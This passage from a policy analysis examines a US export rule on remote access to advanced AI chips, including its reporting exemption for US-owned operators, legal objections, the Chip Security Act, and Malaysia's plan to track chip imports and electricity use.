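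The rule's preamble, the explanation printed before the regulation, appears to contradict itself on whether the exemption lasts. In the summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the licence requirement will not apply to commercial recommender systems. But Katten reports that another passage lets operators serving these systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. Holland & Knight say the regulation itself contains the exemption and the report needed to use it. A regulation would normally prevail over its preamble, so the exemption probably stands. BIS may have meant the 90-day passage for operators whose suppliers file no report, though Katten sensibly advises companies to confirm this before relying on it.

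### An exemption for American owners

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. A supplier would therefore need a licence to send even one H100 to a Malaysian bank.

The supplier does not need one if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. It must instead report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month, which leaves one day for a shipment on Monday 30 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report must identify:

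- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any other end users;
- the product, its export class and its TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

These reports would let BIS total the chips and TPP for each American company and each country. They cover transactions but not current holdings, which the rescinded programme for approved operators would have covered.

An American owner can rent its chips to anyone, so its nationality is weak evidence of who uses them. BIS therefore applies the 12-million limit to American-owned data centres abroad as well. The exemption would let an American company in Malaysia receive chips without a destination licence, but the company would still need authorisation before providing 800 of them to a Chinese company.

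From 19 November, BIS should have either a licence application or a monthly report for most lawful new shipments of advanced chips to the five countries. A few licence exceptions remain, and these records do not cover chips that arrived before that date.

BIS's list of high-risk countries names five and does not include the United Arab Emirates, though law firms have disagreed over whether it belongs there. Holland & Knight include the Emirates in their account of the new licence requirements, while others name only the five. Legal 500 explains that the country has separate treatment under amendments from July 2026. Suppliers need licences for most shipments there, but BIS presumes that it will approve them. They need no licence if the final recipient and every user are on a list of approved organisations. Exporters who read only the list of five might wrongly conclude that they never need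 a licence to ship to the Emirates.

### Arguments over the rule

BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company may not buy a thousand H100s because of what it could do with them, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chips remotely. This argument is persuasive for large, long-term rentals, which give the customer much the same computing power as owning the chips. It is weaker for short rentals, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer's access but cannot take back exported chips.

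Much of the detailed early commentary came from law firms that advise chip suppliers and data centres. Their main legal objection concerns BIS's authority. WilmerHale point out that BIS seems to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide, as well as the export of chips. BIS had previously supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to regulate such services.

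BIS can answer that the licence requirement applies to hardware. This argument is strong when a supplier is about to ship new chips, because BIS has long restricted exports by end use. It is weaker when a data centre already has its chips and changes customers, because BIS has to call that change a transfer, and a court might find this a strained use of the word.

The commercial objections are about uncertainty and cost. A data centre may have to identify its customers' owners, find out what models they train, and total the computing power they use across linked sites. Larger data centres are more likely to have the staff for this. A small operator might find it simpler to refuse all customers with a connection to China, including many that the rule allows.

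Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity across sites. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips, addresses smuggling more than rental. A House committee approved it in March 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. If both chambers have not passed the bill when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

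Location checks do not show who is using a chip, so they would not be enough to enforce the November rule. Customer records would miss chips smuggled to China, because the smuggler won't list anyone as renting them. An authority would need both kinds of evidence to know where chips are and who uses them.

### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Malaysia is planning something closer to a national declaration. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November the country's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their electricity use. The requirement is meant to cover chips under US export controls. The minister has also acknowledged that officials do not know who imports these chips.

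If only data centres have to declare, officials will still miss chips that a distributor keeps in a warehouse or sells abroad before any data centre receives them. Officials could identify the importer from customs records if the forms distinguish AI accelerators from ordinary computer parts. The allegations about Megaspeed, which has data centres in Malaysia, also depend on the difference between chips imported and chips found at known sites.

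Electricity use could not replace a chip count. A data centre drawing 10 megawatts could be running 10,000 H100s at one kilowatt each, or about 4,500 chips at 2.2 kilowatts each, Epoch AI's figure for the chips CoreWeave was installing in early 2026. If half the power went to ordinary servers, the number could be as low as 2,300. Chips also use less power when lightly used, and those in storage use none.

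A Chinese company could pass BIS's threshold with about 760 H100s, which draw roughly 0.76 megawatts. That could be a minor part of a large data centre's load, and the meter reading would be the same whether the customer was Chinese or Malaysian.

Power data is much more useful alongside a list of chips. If an operator declared imports of 20,000 H100s but drew only 5 megawatts, it would have enough electricity for about 5,000 of them. Officials could ask where the other 15,000 were. The operator might say they were boxed in a warehouse, installed in a building still waiting for its power connection, or lawfully sold, and officials could check each explanation.

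They could also compare the declarations with American records. BIS should now have a licence application or monthly report for most new shipments to Malaysia, and Malaysian officials can enter the buildings where the chips are supposed to be. If the two totals for a company differed, both governments would have a reason to investigate. The governments would first need to agree to share the figures, and Malaysia would have to ask for dates and serial numbers as well as totals.

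No other country appears to require owners to declare all the AI chips they hold. The European Union collects data on the electricity use of larger data centres but not on their chips, and the American reports cover particular transactions. Malaysia's plan, as announced, covers imports. Unless Malaysia also requires owners to report sales, losses and scrapped chips, its count of the chips in the country will become less accurate each year.
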